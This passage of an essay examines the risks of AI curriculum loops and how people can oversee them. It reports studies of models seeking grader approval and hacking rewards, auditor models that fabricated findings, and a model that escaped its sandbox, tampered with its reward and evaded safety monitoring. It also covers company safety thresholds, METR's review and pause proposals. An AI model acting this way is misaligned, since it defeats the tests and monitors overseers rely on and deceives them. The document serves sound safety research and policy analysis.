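The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the 9% rate is the more striking result. The model could keep its promise, and mostly did when it believed honesty would score well.

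The same trend appeared in harmless choices, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict in the documents was between users and leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed little over the run. This suggests that training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

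Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while versions that others had trained to hack their rewards shifted by 86 points. Learning to cheat on a few tasks can therefore make a model more likely to follow a grader's preferences in general. This matters for loops run by researcher agents, because some of these agents have already gamed PostTrainBench.

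In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may be less capable than o3 or have had less of this training, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but we can't yet assume the effect is general.

*Fitness-Seekers*, by the safety organisation Redwood Research, calls it "far from certain" that models will develop such motives. One reason is a technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a rewarded shortcut is allowed. Taking the shortcut is then consistent with following instructions, so training doesn't have to favour a model that defies them.

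### Whether more varied tasks make this more likely

Developers want challengers to write varied problems, because a solver soon stops learning from narrow ones, but some theoretical work suggests that variety may have a drawback. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

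A blog post, *Physics of RL*, gives a simple model of why this might happen. Let *p* be the chance that a model thinks about its reward during an attempt. Then:

expected reward = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Here *a* is the average reward when the model thinks about reward, and *b* is the average when it just does the task. If *a* is larger, training increases *p*. The model also gets better at the task itself, which raises *b* and narrows the gap. With only one kind of task, *b* may catch up with *a* before *p* has grown much.

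Suppose there are a hundred kinds of task, and skill at one doesn't help with the others. Each kind raises only its own *b*, but all hundred raise *p*, because thinking about what the grader wants helps with every kind. In this model, the rarer such thinking is at the start, the more kinds of task it takes before reward-seeking wins. If the range of tasks keeps growing, a developer can't rely on that initial rarity to prevent reward-seeking.

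The result assumes that thinking about reward gives an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as ordinary skill does. The second assumption is doubtful for skills such as arithmetic and careful reading, which are also useful almost everywhere and should also improve with training on varied tasks. The post warns against taking its details too seriously.

Applying this to curriculum loops is an inference. R-Zero's penalty for repetition and DiagEvo's memory of weaknesses both push a challenger to vary its questions, but these are all short-answer math questions, and skill at one kind usually helps with another. Under the model, this variety should carry little risk. The concern applies more to a challenger that writes agentic tasks across software, science and office work, where skills transfer less and an automated grader may be one of the few things the tasks have in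 common.

The way loops select problems could add to the effect. Suppose a challenger writes an impossible task with a faulty verifier, and the solver tricks the verifier in three of eight attempts. The difficulty looks ideal at a 37.5% pass rate, so a loop that judges tasks by pass rate alone would keep this one and train the solver on those three attempts. The same loop would discard an impossible task with a sound verifier. As the solver got better at tricking verifiers, more faulty tasks would fall within the target range. AutoDataBench's check for verifiers that accept wrong answers addresses this risk only as far as the judging model can recognise the faults.

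In a closed loop like R-Zero, the solver's answers are graded against its own majority vote. A model that seeks reward would try to predict its own most common answer, which might make it stick more closely to that answer without making it deceptive. Seeking a high grade is more dangerous when the grader is meant to measure what people want.

### Filtering and auditing the data

Developers can store, search and filter a loop's problems and answers before training, since they are all text. That should catch openly harmful content and some faulty verifiers. It would not have caught the traits in the number lists, because those lists had already passed a strict filter.

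Nief and colleagues describe earlier work showing that a few tokens carry the signal for hidden traits, those where the teacher and the student would have made different predictions. When researchers excluded those tokens from training, the effect disappeared. A simpler precaution is to have a model from a different family write the data, but the developer then depends on that model's habits and has to pay to use it.

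Filtering also does not stop a trait that spreads because it occurs alongside rewarded behaviour. The solver's behaviour can change even when the training text is harmless, as Absolute Zero's programs mostly were. To detect such changes, developers need to test the trained model.

AI systems can do some of this testing. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover behaviours that the researchers had planted in them. The trained model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and almost never raised a false alarm.

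An auditor trained by reinforcement learning can develop the same kind of fault it is meant to find. In early attempts, the researchers rewarded the auditor for findings that looked alarming, and it learned to manufacture them. They then rewarded it for identifying the planted behaviour, and it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. They succeeded by having a judge compare two audits of the same model and by also giving the auditor practice on models with no planted behaviour.

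### Using the same methods for safety training

If generated data can spread bad traits, it may also spread good ones. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on a large scale in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They listed 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and 12 settings, such as health and law. A language model combined one trait with one setting to write a difficult conversation and criteria for judging the response. In one conversation, a director wants to update the software on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good response proposes a workaround or a small, reversible trial.

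These conversations made up 5% of a reinforcement learning run, and ordinary training data made up the rest. A comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety and related behaviour, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and three showed a significant decline.

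A model trained only on conversations about health still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including ones for deception and for reward hacking in code. The behavior of the model trained on the full range of conversations also worsened less when the researchers later fine-tuned it on harmful medical answers. This is encouraging for a loop, where each round might undo some of the previous round's safety training.

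Outside researchers have partly confirmed the result. OpenAI's conversations are not public, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) wrote their own for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They reproduced the main findings on the open model GPT-OSS-20B after 100 training steps, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

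Højmark and colleagues point out that in all such training, a reward-seeker can learn what a safety grader rewards without coming to care about safety, just as the late version of o3 kept its promise when it expected honesty to score well. Good results on many unfamiliar evaluations make this less likely but can't rule it out, because a capable model may recognise an unfamiliar test as an evaluation. Combining safety conversations with Højmark and colleagues' test would show whether the training had reduced reward-seeking or only taught the model what one more grader rewards.

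OpenAI's experiment also wasn't a curriculum loop, because the model that wrote the conversations didn't choose their topics based on the trained model's results. Researchers could next add a small share of such conversations to every round of a loop like Absolute Zero, then test safety every few steps, as Shao and colleagues did. If 5% of the data were enough to stop the decline in safety, developers could prevent much of the damage with little extra data. If safety still declined, they would need to find out whether a challenger could find the solver's unsafe behaviour and write new conversations about it fast enough to stop the decline.

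## How people could keep oversight of these loops

Testing a model every few steps helps only if someone can act on the results before training moves on. A curriculum loop makes this harder because it removes the people who would have worked through each new task and shortens the time between choosing what to teach and the model learning it. A mistake can therefore affect several rounds before anyone notices.

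*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls the danger an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap because agents produce more code, data and decisions to check, while people who stop doing hands-on work lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave fuller records than people do and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that staff would not accept. Researchers freed from routine work could spend the time on checking, though they could also use it to make models more capable.

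### How much training data people ever checked

People never looked closely at most of the data that models learned from, though the argument assumes they did. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 350,000 years to read them. The people who chose and filtered the text could have read only a tiny sample of it.

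People focused mostly on much smaller sets of demonstrations and reinforcement learning tasks, which a curriculum loop replaces. Even for these sets, software may do much of the checking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a system that automatically reviewed every training environment before and during a run, while people judged the ones it flagged. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them.

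In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had left some flawed environments in training for longer by dismissing the software's warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic tested the effect of such flaws by training a model on 80 real environments that let models cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's production models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment concentrated flaws that a normal training run would mix with sound tasks, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its usual size.

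Anthropic doesn't report how many of its environments AI wrote, so this is evidence about how many environments there are more than who wrote them. It supports the narrower argument that a curriculum loop would add far more material to a review process that Anthropic has already struggled to keep up with.

### What the company thresholds cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that sets out which AI abilities call for stronger precautions, and all three include AI research. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, either of two conditions is enough:

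- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI capabilities improve, or look likely to improve, at twice the best rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

That earlier rate must have lasted at least three model generations. Doubling it is a demanding standard because gains multiply. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is 9-fold. Fitting two such years of progress into one would require an 81-fold gain.

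The July version also settled a disputed case by specifying that the threshold isn't crossed if AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors slow it down equally. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

For models at this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for training data that conflicts with Claude's published principles. It also plans alignment tests and a public report with outside review. The policy recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, including a strong argument that models have not acquired dangerous goals, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

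OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) tracks "AI Self-improvement" and commits the company not to deploy models above its thresholds without sufficient safeguards. The online critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* focuses on the highest threshold, Critical. One sign that a model has reached it is that progress between model generations becomes five times faster for several months. At that speed, three years of progress would take about seven months, so the critique argues that the threshold would be recognized too late. It also objects that the framework doesn't define how much improvement counts as a generation, and that no outside evaluator checked GPT-5.5 in this category.

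The critique instead proposes halting development once a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. This threshold is clearer but hard to test. In spring 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours, because METR had run out of longer tasks. In August, OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

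Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets critical levels for machine learning research, at which a model's research ability could, if poorly managed, reduce society's ability to manage AI risks. Once a model reaches such a level, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable, with the help of a written safety case, before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways. Further development requires only adequate security for the model's weights. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls it an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgment.

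Automated data generation alone would probably not cross these thresholds. It does not replace all of Anthropic's researchers. By Amdahl's law, making data work instant would double the pace of progress only if that work had taken up half of all research effort, and would reach OpenAI's factor of five only if it had taken up 80%. A loop could have a larger effect if plentiful tasks also made the models much better, but the company would then be measuring the loop's result rather than the loop itself. Google's levels concern a model's research ability, and writing training data is one part of that ability.

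A company could therefore hand all its task writing to agents without triggering any of these precautions. Another rule in Anthropic's policy comes closer to covering these loops. It requires Anthropic's regular Risk Reports to include any model the company uses internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", even if it never releases the model.

Companies can also reword their thresholds, and Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI research twice since February 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold when a seemingly harmless model crosses it, but also to act on an obviously dangerous model that technically falls short. He would rather they honoured thresholds even when a crossing seems not to matter, since that is the purpose of a commitment.

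### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Even with a well-worded threshold, developers need evidence that a model is below it. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found this evidence inadequate.

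The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they could all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked reassuring.

Five people initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them individually, and four then chose the lowest option. The fifth never answered directly, and METR pointed out that Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the survey's wording might have influenced the answers, because one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

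METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. Progress could still become much faster if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Curriculum loops are this kind of partial automation, so an assessment that covers only full automation would miss their contribution.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported this, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It recommended larger surveys with neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%", and suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending. Better surveys would not replace the tests that no longer work, though. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes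 Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company was less confident than before because its most concrete evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

### Which measurements would reveal a loop

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research automation and its effects. They did not design these measures for curriculum loops, so the right-hand column is inferred from how each measure works.

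| Measure | Would it reveal a curriculum loop? |
|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | No, it shows what a model can do, not how a company uses it |
| AI performance compared with people and mixed teams | No, for the same reason |
| Planted sabotage, to see whether oversight catches it | No, but it could test whether anyone would notice bad training problems |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | No, but they could reveal harm that a loop had done |
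| Compute needed for a given performance | No, it may show faster progress but not the cause |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Yes, if they ask about data work |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Only if the company counts choosing training data as one |
| How researchers spend their time | Partly, because they would spend less time writing tasks |
| Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | Yes, if the company includes training problems |
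| Incidents of AI subverting research | Only if an agent tampers with data or a verifier |
| Number and performance of researchers | Hardly, because contractors write many tasks |
| How the company divides its compute | Partly, because generating problems uses compute |
| Compute's share of research spending | Hardly, because many other things affect it |
| What AI may do without human approval | Yes, if the list covers adding training data |

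According to Chan and colleagues, a permission list is one of the easiest places to start, though the company must keep it up to date. The list would show that a loop can run unattended, but not whether that causes harm. Defect records would help show whether it does, but they need the most work because someone has to trace each fault back to the people or systems that made and reviewed the item.

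None of the 14 metrics directly counts the share of training problems that AI wrote or the share that a person read. A company could probably calculate both from its own records. Together they would show whether people were losing oversight of the training data. General measures of automation give only indirect evidence of this.

### Logs, hidden tests and human approval

Developers can log every problem, answer and reward in a loop and save the model regularly so they can undo damage. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a version of Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding many caveats to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments and resumed, losing three days of training.

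Logs help only if someone examines the right ones. Anthropic generally checked only a sample of its evaluation records, after the evaluations had run. In July, a disclosure by OpenAI prompted the company to investigate, and it found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. People can't read most of the logs, so AI has to, and Anthropic warns in its policy that capable models might manipulate the evidence. A model trained in a loop could also learn to evade its monitor if the monitor's warnings affected the reward. Anthropic adapted its training monitor to avoid encouraging this.

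Developers can check what the model has learned, without relying on the logs, by using tests that no part of the loop can see. AIDE² graded its rewrites on private data in this way. The test needs to be large enough to reveal rare problems. If a problem appears in 1% of a model's answers, a test of 300 questions has a 95% chance of showing it at least once. If it appears in 0.1% of answers, the developer needs about 3,000 questions for the same chance.

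Hidden tests also become less useful over time. Choosing between versions of a model by their scores gradually fits the model to the test, so the developer needs a second test that it rarely uses. People have to keep writing harder questions as models improve. Hidden tests are more dependable for finding lost skills than for finding concealed aims, because models may recognise a test.

Human approval between rounds is the most direct way to restore the missing check. Nobody could read all 300 problems carefully within one of Question-begets-Question's 90-minute rounds, but reviewing 30 random ones for two minutes each would add an hour to the round. If 10% of the problems were faulty, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If 1% were faulty, the chance would be 26%. Sampling can catch a loop that has gone badly wrong, but it will usually miss a rare fault.

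Over 20 rounds, this would take 20 hours, which is manageable for one project. In a company running many loops, review would soon limit how fast the loops could run, and pressure to approve quickly would grow. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly declared false alarms, which shows that human review doesn't guarantee a careful decision. A less demanding rule would require approval only when a loop changes its verifier, its goals or the kinds of task it writes, so reviewers would make fewer decisions and could spend longer on each.

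### Outside assessors and disclosure rules

A good outside assessor has less reason to approve a loop than staff do, because staff who stop one delay their own employer's work. Anthropic's policy requires that reviewers have no financial interest in the company, but they still depend on it for access. Anthropic could veto publication of the May review. It removed nothing, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. Redactions can still matter a great deal, as METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research speed showed.

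Anthropic must get a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model above the research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can also request one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Trust had not requested one for the August report, though METR still reviewed the section on automated research.

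Assessors also work more slowly than a loop. Anthropic gives them 30 days to comment, and a loop could run 480 rounds of 90 minutes each in that time. Assessors can judge whether the safeguards are sound but can't approve each round. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review.

Disclosure laws can apply to developers that would never invite an assessor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. It applies to released models, but to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A loop that trains an unreleased model might therefore not be covered.

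The rules must also define which developers they cover. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. This would exempt most academic groups. But as training becomes more efficient, a smaller developer could build a dangerous model without meeting the definition. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

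Companies may resist publishing figures that reveal how they do research. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but hide which company had stopped checking its data. Someone would also need the authority and expertise to act on what companies disclose.

### Whether to pause

Every one of these remedies costs time or money, and a developer that slows down alone may fall behind. In its June essay on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic supports having the option of a coordinated pause and expects that it would take part under these conditions:

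- Other developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, stop under the same terms.
- Each can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement specifies what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Verification is the hardest of these. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment, and that whoever cheats could take the lead. Arms control treaties have solved comparable problems, but building the necessary trust and inspection systems took decades. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change which company was in front.

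One criticism is that these conditions could excuse a company from ever stopping. Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping its own risks at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people, but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise them. Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a model above the research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model. But it concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether such a promise applies.

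Another concern is that companies can keep using models internally without releasing them. In August, Anthropic had a model stronger than its public ones and no plans to release it. An analyst told Axios that if other companies slowed down while Anthropic kept working internally, it would probably be first to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Withholding a model does little to slow a curriculum loop, because an unreleased model can still write its successor's training data.

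Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. At the end of August, it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". This goes further than wanting the option to slow down, but the mechanism would still depend on other companies and governments.

Shorter pauses have proved practical. Besides its April freeze, Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer, and eWeek reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Both companies stopped the kind of training that curriculum loops supply with problems, and did so without an agreement with competitors. But each chose its own terms, and outsiders had little way to check them.

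A pause aimed only at curriculum loops would be even harder to verify than one on large training runs. SOAR needed 32 processors for about two days, which any company with a data center could hide among its ordinary work. Inspectors would be more likely to find the large runs that turn such experiments into leading models, so an enforceable pause would probably have to target those and let small-scale research on loops continue.
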